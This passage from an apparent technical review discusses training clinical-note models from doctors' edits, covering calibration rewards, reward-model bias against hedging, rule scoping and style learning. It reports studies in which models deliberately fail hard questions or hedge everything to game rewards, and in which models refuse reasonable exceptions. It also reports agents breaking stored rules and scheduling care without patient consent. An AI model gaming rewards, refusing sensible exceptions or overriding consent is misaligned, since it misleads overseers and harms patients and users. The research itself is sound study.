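3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c). A right answer stated with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

The Brier penalty by itself violates only the third condition, since a right answer with zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. As an honest model's chance c of being right increases, its average reward changes at the rate f(c) − g(c). The second condition ensures that this gap never shrinks as c grows. If the gap isn't negative at zero, as the third condition requires, then it isn't negative anywhere, and a better answer never earns less on average.

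RLCR satisfies all three conditions, but only just. Its ratio is always −2, and at zero confidence right and wrong answers both earn 0. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the third condition, because the average reward for an honest answer becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. At 30%, an honest answer earns an average of −0.12, while a wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0. A developer who increases the penalty to improve calibration therefore gives the model an incentive to fail the harder questions.

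The conditions also connect RLCR to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues describe. Suppose a model can enter its answer in many quizzes, each with its own confidence threshold t above which guessing is worthwhile, and does so only where t is below its stated confidence q. If each quiz has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues show that every reward meeting the conditions is a weighted sum of scores from such quizzes, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

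To see whether models learn to exploit bad rewards, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on several datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the HotpotQA columns, they removed two paragraphs at random, which made a question harder if the paragraphs were relevant. "Log penalty" replaces the Brier penalty with another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. When this is added to a reward for correctness, the total favors a deliberately wrong answer if the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

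| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness, log penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |

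With the Brier penalty alone, the model almost completely stopped giving right answers. With the double penalty, it lost 16% of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions but 54% on hard ones, as the theory predicts. A developer looking only at overall accuracy could miss a loss concentrated on hard questions, especially if training was improving the model in other ways.

The theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. The double penalty had little effect on the hard BigMath problems, although the model's chances on most of them were presumably below 50%. On DeepMath it wiped out accuracy even on the easy problems, although the model could learn to solve more than half of them. The model may have started below 50% on those problems and learned to fail them before it could improve.

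The failing models sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The grading counts this as an error, but it may be the reply we want when a HotpotQA question comes without the paragraphs needed to answer it. Some of the loss on hard questions is therefore less serious than it looks, but the collapse on DeepMath is as serious as it looks.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good results. One reward that met them, designed to penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, reached only 33% on the easy DeepMath problems. A log penalty scaled down to about a fifth of its size caused no visible loss, even though it breaks the third condition at confidences below 0.5%. Developers can satisfy that condition by keeping stated confidence at or above 0.5%.

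### Reward models that penalize hedging

These methods require the model to state its confidence as a percentage and give an answer that a program can check. A discharge note expresses doubt in words, and training for open-ended writing often relies on a reward model, which may be biased for or against those words.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They compared plain answers ("The answer is...") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). If a reward model can tell right from wrong on a question, they argue, it should rank the four possibilities in this order:

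1. Right and plain
2. Right and hedged
3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and plain

When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged one. A model trained on such scores would learn to drop its hedges whether or not it was right.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found this bias in an open reward model. In the human preference data used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. That difference is small, but the model's average scores were far apart, at 4.03 for the openings of plain answers, 0.82 for openings such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 for hedged ones. Raters seemed to dislike doubt rather than to like emphatic certainty. Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model along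 with four newer ones that performed far better on standard benchmarks, so progress on those benchmarks hasn't removed the bias.

Their repair doesn't require retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before computing the score. The researchers average these lists over hedged answers and over plain answers to the same questions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from every answer before scoring it:

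h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes everything along the hedging direction. After this repair, all five reward models penalized hedging less. They still scored plain wording higher on questions where they could pick the right answer, but now scored hedged wording higher on questions where they couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

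In a second test, the researchers added the labels "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers instead of phrases. They then measured the correlation between the label a reward model favored and whether it had picked the right answer, with 1 being a perfect match. They built the directions for this test from these labels and tried them at different strengths.

| Reward model | No repair | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
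|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full repair doubled the correlation for one model but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, whose preferences already contained useful information about confidence. Developers would need questions with known answers to choose how strongly to apply the repair. Even the best result, 0.39, is far from reliable. Fein and colleagues didn't train a writing model on the repaired scores, so there is no direct evidence yet that the repair makes models hedge at the right times.

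Models may also hedge everything to avoid being marked wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a safeguard against this. A program counts words such as "possibly" and "probably", allows a number that depends on the description's length, and cuts the reward by about 10% for each one beyond that. Five extra hedges cut it by 39%. This may stop the abuse, but it treats justified and unjustified hedges alike. A proper scoring rule discourages both overconfidence and excessive hedging, because it penalizes confidence in claims that turn out to be false and doubt about claims that turn out to be true.

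### Checking "probable pneumonia" against outcomes

The hospital can't apply a proper scoring rule to the discharge note using the doctor's edit alone, because the edit doesn't show what probability each wording stands for or whether the patient really had pneumonia.

Suppose the hospital reads plain "pneumonia" as 100% and "probable pneumonia" as 70%, and that 70% of patients with charts like this one have pneumonia. The RLCR rewards would be:

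| Wording | Patient has pneumonia | Patient doesn't | Average over many patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" (100%) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| "Probable pneumonia" (70%) | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |

The overconfident wording scores higher for seven patients out of ten, and its disadvantage appears only when the hospital averages over many patients. Measuring calibration error on one patient is also pointless, because even a perfectly calibrated model can't get zero. If it states 70%, the error is 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the outcome.

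The edit also reflects information the model may not have had. Suppose 85% of patients with such a chart have pneumonia, but the doctor listened to this patient's chest and lowered the figure to 70%. A model that stated 85% would be well calibrated, and the doctor would still be right to change it. A doctor who leaves "pneumonia" unchanged doesn't confirm that the model was right to be certain. The doctor's 70% differs from the soft labels discussed earlier, which record how sure the doctor is of the edit, not how likely the diagnosis is.

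Training on such edits would probably still make the model hedge more often, since clinicians in the study of ambient AI documentation mentioned earlier added hedges more often than they removed them. That might offset a reward model's bias against hedging, but the model could write "probable" more often and still put it in the wrong notes.

The word "probable" also has no fixed meaning. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. The models also differed between languages. For example, when GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Plain wording can also convey certainty, so a family doctor who reads "pneumonia" may well take the diagnosis as settled.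 In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with expressions of certainty.

A hospital could avoid guessing at meanings by having the model state a percentage next to each uncertain diagnosis and then converting the percentage to agreed wording. ConfTuner offers some support for this, since models trained on percentages could also use "high", "medium" and "low", and gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones more often than the untrained models did.

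The hospital would then need to record, for each draft:

- the percentage the model stated, before any doctor edited it
- the diagnosis that later evidence supported, such as laboratory results, further scans or the course of the illness
- the information the model had, so that the hospital can check groups of similar patients separately

The check must include patients whose diagnosis nobody questioned. Doctors order more tests when they are unsure, so a sample of retested patients would contain too many doubtful cases and make the model look more overconfident than it is. A random sample avoids this if the hospital follows up every patient in it. The hospital would need about 320 diagnoses stated at 70% confidence to estimate the share that are correct to within five percentage points, and about as many for each other confidence level near the middle of the scale. RLCR had large errors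 on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests repeating the check whenever the model, the hospital or the mix of patients changes.

The hospital could use this data to train the model with RLCR or ConfTuner. None of the studies described here did so with clinical notes, but forecasting offers a partial precedent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes models trained with Brier rewards on questions about events whose outcomes are now known. It reports that one model with 14 billion parameters matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. The survey also warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely justifies what happened, which is another reason to train on many patients.

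Unlike most forecasting questions, a diagnosis may never be settled. If a patient recovers on antibiotics, the illness may have been pneumonia or an infection that would have cleared up anyway. A panel of doctors who haven't seen the model's percentage could review the later records and decide on a diagnosis. For those patients, the hospital would be measuring how well the model predicts the panel's judgment, and any bias the doctors share would pass into the model's confidence.

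## Limiting a correction to the cases it fits

The doctor's dose correction came with an exception for patients with poor kidney function, whose dose should be left for a doctor to check. A model that learns the correction without the exception will copy the charted dose for those patients too. The corrected note can't prevent this because the patient in it has healthy kidneys.

### Why one case leaves the scope open

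At least three rules fit the corrected note.

| Rule | The corrected note | A different drug | Poor kidney function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the charted dose of every drug | 500 mg | Copy | Copy |
| Copy the charted dose of this antibiotic only | 500 mg | No change | Copy |
| Copy every charted dose unless the kidneys are poor | 500 mg | Copy | Leave for a doctor |

All three rules give 500 mg for this patient, so the note fits them equally well. More notes help only if they include patients for whom the rules give different doses. If 5% of patients have poor kidney function, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 corrected notes include no such patient.

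### Ripple-down rules

People who built expert systems, which reason from rules that experts supply, faced this problem long before language models. One solution, from around 1990, is ripple-down rules. The expert narrows a rule each time the system makes a mistake, rather than trying to state the rule's full scope in advance. UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, a page about the method's main papers, summarizes the argument that experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion but can justify it in a particular context.

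The system starts with a default rule. It stores each later rule with the case that prompted it, called its cornerstone case. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert supplies the right one and picks a feature that distinguishes the new case from the faulty rule's cornerstone case. *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) explains that the two cases can't share this feature. The system then adds the new rule as an exception to the faulty one.

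Suppose the doctor's original correction became rule 1, "copy the charted dose". Two further rounds might go like this:

1. A patient with poor kidney function arrives, and rule 1 copies her charted dose. The doctor says to leave it for a doctor to check. The system lists how this patient differs from the one behind rule 1: she has poor kidney function, she is 84, and she takes a water pill. The doctor picks the kidneys, which creates rule 2.
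2. Another patient also has poor kidney function, but a pharmacist has already adjusted his charted dose to allow for it. Rule 2 leaves the dose for a doctor. The doctor says to copy it, and picks the pharmacist's adjustment as the difference from the patient behind rule 2. This creates rule 3.

| Rule | Condition | Conclusion | Exception to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | Keep the dose in the draft | |
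| 1 | The chart lists a dose | Copy the charted dose | Default |
| 2 | Poor kidney function | Leave the dose for a doctor | Rule 1 |
| 3 | A pharmacist has adjusted the dose for the kidneys | Copy the charted dose | Rule 2 |

For each new patient, the system starts at the default and moves on to an exception whenever that exception's condition holds. The last rule it reaches gives the conclusion. Exceptions can be nested much deeper than this. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes a system for analyzing questions that has five levels of exceptions.

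Rule 2 can't undo the original correction, because the original patient doesn't meet its condition. But its scope may still be wrong. If the doctor had picked the patient's age as the condition, rule 2 would still have fixed her note, but the system would also have sent healthy 84-year-olds to a doctor and copied full doses for younger patients with kidney disease until someone noticed. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that the system should request help with cases beyond its competence. For example, it could issue a warning when a patient's kidney function is lower than in any case rule 1 has handled before.

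### What pathologists did with their edits

*Peirs* (Edwards, Malor and colleagues, 1993) describes a system that used ripple-down rules to write comments on chemical test results and that pathologists maintained themselves. *Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013) reports on a commercial successor, using logs from 12 laboratories for April to September 2011. The laboratories' 185 rule bases processed about 7.5 million reports, and the laboratories sent out 85.4% of them without a manual check.

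The 85.4% reflects pathologists' trust in the system rather than its accuracy. They decided what share of each kind of report to release unchecked after seeing how often staff changed reports of that kind. It's impossible to tell from the logs how many of the unchecked reports were wrong. Compton also helped develop the method, and the company that sells the software published the paper.

Staff changed about 106,000 reports, 9.7% of those they checked, but only 3.5% of those changes led to a new rule, about 3,700 rules in total. Some edits removed internal notes that were never meant for the patient's doctor. Others reflected a trainee's taste in wording, and the senior pathologist sometimes preferred the original. The proportion of edited reports that led to rules varied a lot, and was 53% at a laboratory that wrote detailed letters about bone density.

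Training a language model on every signed note treats every edit as a general lesson, but these pathologists treated very few that way. Asking the doctor "Should this apply to other patients?" would separate general lessons from edits meant for one patient, with one click. Adding a rule can also be quick. According to *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), experts kept adding rules for years and could do so quickly however large or old the rule base was.

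Ripple-down rules work best when each case is a list of named features, such as test results. Language models process free text, which has unlimited possible features, so researchers have tried generating the distinguishing cases instead.

### How C3PO generates cases on both sides of the boundary

Researchers working on model editing had already tried to limit a change, usually a corrected fact, to a small set of related inputs. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to general comments on a model's behavior, using a method called C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization). The method starts from a single written comment and builds three sets of prompts. In one example, the comment asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with only code and no explanation.

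| Set | Example prompt | What training should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Remove the explanation |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Keep the old answer |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Keep the old answer |

GPT-4 writes the prompts in the first two sets, and the third comes from an existing collection. The model in training answers all the prompts as it normally would. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the comment, which gives a preference pair for each of those prompts. The loss is:

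L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near scope)

The first term is the usual DPO loss, with the revised answer marked as better. The other two are imitation losses on the model's original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves those answers.

The near-scope prompts are near misses, cases that resemble the target but fall just outside it. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) traces this idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning. It also reports that, during a critical phase of training, an extra negative example can raise accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. However, its negative examples are bad answers, not questions whose answers a correction shouldn't change.

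Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B using 100 comments, half written by them and half by GPT-4. In the table, in-scope adherence runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no improvement over the original model. Change outside the scope is the average change on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and should be as close to 0 as possible.

| Method | In-scope adherence | Change outside the scope |
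|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitation of revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitation of revised answers and preserved old answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralization, but the detailed results look better. The change outside the comment's scope was 0.50 with the comment in the prompt and 0.15 with C3PO, a 70% reduction. But C3PO also reduced adherence by 17% where the comment did apply.

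DPO without the preserved answers did badly on both measures. The researchers' overall score averages in-scope adherence with one minus the change outside the scope, so a model that ignored every comment would score 0.50. This version of DPO scored 0.40, and C3PO scored 0.71. GPT-4 wrote many of the test prompts and judged most of the answers, which may have favored a method that also used GPT-4 for its training prompts.

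Stephan and colleagues also trained on each comment in a pair separately and added the resulting weight changes. Across ten pairs, this worked about as well as applying one comment at a time. This is promising for unrelated comments, but it is little evidence of how the method would handle a rule and its exception, which have to interact.

C3PO would run into two problems with the dose rule. First, GPT-4 has to infer the scope from the comment. "The discharge dose has to match the medication chart" doesn't mention kidneys, so the in-scope prompts could easily include a patient with kidney disease, and training would then reinforce the mistake the doctor wants to avoid. The doctor could catch this by checking a few generated cases before training. Second, C3PO preserves the model's old behavior outside the scope, which here means writing a dose that doesn't match the chart. For patients with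 poor kidney function, the model should instead leave the dose for a doctor, so this exception needs its own preference pairs.

### Newer models still apply rules too widely

Much stronger models than Mistral-7B also have trouble with scope. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a stored preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for following the preference. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has plenty of credit in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

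When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. Both answers were appropriate in only 4% to 18%. Seven of the eight models did much better when they chose from four ready-made replies, making both choices correctly in 54% to 66% of pairs. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success with written answers from 18% to 27%.

Some of these failures are debatable. Claude Opus 5 told the user with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere, which a fussy coffee drinker might welcome. The researchers also left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, for example by giving one piece of advice for dining alone and another for dining with company. Even so, the gap between choosing and writing is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

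Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked for the source of a similar gap in smaller models. When asked only whether each preference applied, Ministral-3-8B correctly rejected 84% of the unsuitable ones on one benchmark. When asked to decide and then write the answer, it rejected only 19%. The researchers measured the decision with a score:

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

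The instruction to write an answer pushed this score toward "apply" before the model wrote anything, but the score still separated suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Subtracting a constant estimated from other examples reduced the misuse and kept most of the proper use. More reasoning didn't help. For a hospital, this suggests using a separate step to decide whether a correction applies before asking the model to draft the note.

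Models also stick too closely to written policies. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared 13 models with 303 people. When a friend had asked for flour costing at most $10 and the price was $10.01, 92% of the people bought it. The models nearly always refused to make exceptions like this. Taking a preference too far is a similar mistake, because in both cases the model applies an instruction where most people would set it aside.

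Fine-tuning on people's explanations brought the models' decisions closer to human ones, and worked better than fine-tuning on yes-or-no decisions alone. For OpenAI's models, 50 explanations were enough to improve decisions in unrelated scenarios as well. Training can therefore teach a general sense of when to make exceptions, which a written list of exceptions does not provide. A hospital may not want this, because a model that has learned to be flexible about a one-cent overrun might also be flexible about a dose.

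### Keeping the correction as a written rule

A correction can also be stored as text outside the model, as ReasonEdit does with people's reasons. The doctor can then read, edit or delete the rule, which isn't possible with a change to the model's weights. In Stephan and colleagues' test, putting the comment in the prompt made the model follow it better than any other method did, but also led to one of the highest rates of applying it where it didn't belong. A stored rule therefore needs to include the conditions for using it. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), for example, saves tested corrections to database queries together with these conditions. A fix that adds 18-year-olds to a search for people "at least 18" must not change a search for people "strictly above 18".

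Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured how often coding agents follow stored corrections. They took 142 corrections from one programmer's real conversations and built 19 new tasks in which some of the same preferences applied. The table gives the average for six models.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system, Mem0 | 42.5% |
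| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks on the result | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made no difference, so the agents weren't failing because they had too many rules to read. They often acknowledged a rule, or even repeated it in their plan, and then broke it. The last row adds both conditions and checks, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The test is also small, with only 29 checks of one person's preferences.

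The full TellOnce system infers each rule's scope, conditions and exceptions from the user's comment. Before the system turns on a check, a model writes examples that comply with the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate model call must label them correctly. These examples serve much the same purpose as C3PO's three sets of prompts. In tests with simulated users, TellOnce violated preferences less often than every other memory system. But on ClawArena, the harder of two benchmarks, at least one violation still occurred in 35% to 69% of rounds, depending on the model.

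Agents in a medical setting ignore rules in a similar way. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients, for example by arranging care or releasing records. The agents opened the written guidance on consent in 76% of runs but often broke it afterward, for instance by scheduling care without the patient's permission. In seven of the hardest scenarios, they achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of those runs passed the strict test.

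### Rules that are wrong, in conflict or out of date

A rule can also be faulty in itself. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that learned to keep reading pages of results until one had fewer items than the page limit. The rule looked reliable because it came from many separate tasks. But the agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. Rewording the rule by hand raised the agent's score on the hardest tasks from 66.7 to 73.0. The dose rule could fail the same way, because hundreds of patients with healthy kidneys would make "copy the charted dose" look well supported without testing its assumption.

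There is less evidence on how often stored rules conflict. Zhou and colleagues compare each new correction with the existing rules, then revise, replace or add to them, and let the user's current instructions override anything stored. They tested these updates mainly in controlled checks of single components, not over months in which a user changes their mind. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which separates bad rules from good rules that an agent misapplied, reports two weaknesses in its own method. Editing one rule can't fix a failure caused by several rules acting together. And once the system adds a condition for when not to apply a rule, later successes can't remove it, so an overly broad exception stays that way. Ripple-down rules handle the second problem better, since an exception can have its own exceptions.

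An agent may keep a rule in its notes after being told to remove it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had saved users' mistaken claims in their notes. Telling the agent to edit its notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. Two requests to edit the notes cut later failures from about 36% to 30%, but roughly three-quarters of the saved claims remained. If a hospital changes its dosing policy, it should delete the old rule from the notes directly and then search for copies, instead of relying on an instruction to the model.

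## Learning stylistic preferences from edits

People rarely write down rules for matters of taste. The doctor who turned the discharge note's bullets into prose didn't say why, but a system can still try to work out the preference from the edit.

### How CIPHER guesses the preference behind an edit

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a method for this called CIPHER. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps written descriptions of the user's taste. Each new task goes through six steps:

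1. CIPHER turns the task's text into a vector and finds the stored tasks with the most similar vectors, usually five.
2. A language model merges the preferences stored with those tasks into one description, such as "concise, with bullet points".
3. The model writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, the model compares the two texts and writes a new guess at the preference behind the edit. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description from step 2.
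6. CIPHER stores the description with the task's vector.

The search in step 1 lets the method account for one person having different preferences for different tasks. For example, a doctor might want prose in discharge notes and bullets in handover lists.

The goal is to reduce the total Levenshtein distance between drafts and edited versions, counted in tokens. Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The user's hidden preference depended on the document's source, which CIPHER didn't receive. For example, the user preferred bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a second-person narrative for Reddit posts. Because GPT-4 otherwise rewrote every draft, it first judged whether a draft fitted the preference and edited it only if it didn't.

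| Method | Total edits, summaries | Total edits, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated after each edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| Five similar past edits, with the model inferring a preference from them | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

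CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails. The paper's figure of 73% for emails comes from a version that used a different text encoder and did worse on summaries. Using one preference description for every document led to more editing of summaries than no learning at all, so applying the wrong preference can be worse than applying none. CIPHER still required about five times as much editing as using the true preference. For summaries, its description was closest to the preference for the correct document source only 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

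The study included two small checks with people. Seven raters preferred CIPHER's summaries to those based on past edits in 11 of 15 cases, by majority vote. Three others edited CIPHER's summaries to fit preferences the researchers gave them. Neither check tested whether CIPHER can learn a real person's taste.

### What edit distance measures

Edit distance is only a rough measure of effort. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, timed four accounting experts as each corrected the same 200 model-written answers. Levenshtein distance correlated with editing time at 0.68, which accounts for a little under half of the variation. One reason is that moving a paragraph takes seconds but counts as deleting and reinserting all of its text.

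The researchers' alternative counts the pieces needed to build the edited text, where a piece can be a whole passage copied from the draft. The experts could also paste from a reference text. When passages copied from that text could also count as single pieces, the measure's correlation with editing time rose to 0.81. On a set of translations corrected in software that didn't support moving blocks of text, the measure did no better than Levenshtein distance.

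Edit distance is an imperfect guide to whether a system has understood someone's taste. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found a correlation of −0.43 between the accuracy of the inferred preference and edit distance in CIPHER's test setting. Two drafts that follow the same preference can differ greatly in wording. Parts of the setting were also too easy, since four of the five preferences for summaries included "short", "brief" or "concise". If a simulated user leaves every adequate draft unedited, edit distance also can't distinguish adequate drafts from excellent ones.

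PROSE learns from texts that the user writes from scratch. It writes a text from its current description of the user's preferences, compares this with the user's text, and revises the description up to five times. It then drops any part of the description that the user's other texts don't support. On a scale where 0 is the score with no information about the preferences and 100 is the score when they are given, PROSE scored 73 and an adapted CIPHER 40. But a CIPHER-like method with PROSE's prompts scored 61, so better prompts account for most of the gain. Putting the user's past texts in the prompt without a description scored 84, and adding PROSE's description raised this to 88. The main argument for written descriptions is therefore that people can read and change them, and that they take up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the past texts.

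### Real people edit less than simulated ones

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of this kind of test with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. Both kinds of user adapted summaries for an assigned audience, such as children watching television. A single edit from the simulated user improved later summaries, and further edits added nothing. With people, putting past edits in the prompt produced no significant improvement.

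A running list of inferred preferences seemed to help people, but the researchers distrust this result because all eight participants in that group mostly cut sentences. In one case, the system recorded that the user had "shortened the summary significantly" but not a target length or a reason, and later summaries were no shorter.

This is weak evidence against CIPHER, since neither method searched for similar tasks and the groups were small. It is better evidence against relying on simulated users. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 34 for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged, but a deployed system would have to learn from such careless editing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) also found that edits were much rarer and smaller than expected when writers had to make an AI paragraph reflect their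 opinion. CIPHER's fifth step treats an untouched draft as confirmation of the current description, but the user may not have bothered to edit it.

When people do edit, the draft still influences the result. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some from scratch and some by editing a model's draft. According to an automatic measure of style, editing moved the drafts toward each person's own writing, but the edited texts remained closer to the model's style than to the person's. They were also more alike across people than texts written from scratch. The participants still considered them just as representative of their own style.

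Edits therefore show the direction of someone's taste but understate how far it is from the model's. A hospital could correct for this with notes that the doctor wrote before it introduced AI drafting. Training on a large amount of a person's own writing can be very effective. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that expert readers strongly preferred human writing when models were prompted to imitate acclaimed authors, but preferred the models' writing after fine-tuning. Some styles are much harder to learn than others. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the share of readers who preferred the AI's version of an author's style ranged from 18% for Tony Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay.

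### What professional writers change

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 trained creative writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits and assigned each to one of seven categories, which the researchers had derived from an earlier round with eight writers.

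| Fault | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, or inconsistent tense | The remaining 17% |

The shares were similar for all three models, so the writers were mostly correcting faults that the models had in common. But the writers didn't agree closely on where the faults were. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, the average overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.23 when the categories also had to match. One writer made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made about six.

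The writers agreed somewhat more on the quality of the finished text. Twelve of them ranked versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing who had edited them. The average rank was 1.5 for paragraphs edited by a writer, 2.0 for those edited by a model and 2.5 for unedited ones. Agreement among the judges was 0.505, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Writers can evidently share a standard for the finished text even when they edit differently.

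A reward model trained on all the writers' edits together should learn mostly the preferences they share. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained several reward models on 1,000 before-and-after pairs from an enlarged version of the corpus. The best one picked the better text 74% of the time on average across five datasets, compared with 64% for o3, the best general-purpose model they tried. One easy dataset inflated this average, because it only required telling professional writing from AI writing, and the reward model scored 99.8% on it. The model scored 73% on new pairs from the writers' edits and 51%, no better than chance, on votes by ordinary users.

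The reward model was still useful for choosing among drafts. Nine professional writers ranked a first draft, a randomly chosen edited version, and the one of 20 versions that the reward model scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, respectively. Individual writers agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when two texts' scores differed by half a point or less on the ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when the gap was above three points, so small differences in score may be matters of taste.

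### Telling a house standard from a habit

A single edit can't show whether a preference is shared, which may be why the automatic tagger of clinicians' edits did about as well as guessing on that question. A hospital needs to compare several doctors' edits of similar drafts. Suppose three doctors each edit 20 notes that contain the same features:

| Edit | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Likely explanation |
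|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns bullets into prose | 18 | 1 | 2 | Doctor A's habit |
| Spells out "pt" as "patient" | 17 | 19 | 16 | House standard |
| Shortens the medical history | 9 | 10 | 8 | Depends on the patient |

The comparison is misleading if the doctors see different kinds of patients or drafts. Doctors B and C may also dislike bullets but lack the time to change them, so the hospital should show them both layouts and ask which they prefer. If the hospital has a style guide, it settles some cases immediately.

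The hospital could then give each doctor i a separate score for a note:

scoreᵢ(note) = shared score(note) + adjustmentᵢ(note)

Training would penalize large adjustments, so a habit would count only after a doctor has shown it repeatedly. A new doctor would start with only the shared score.

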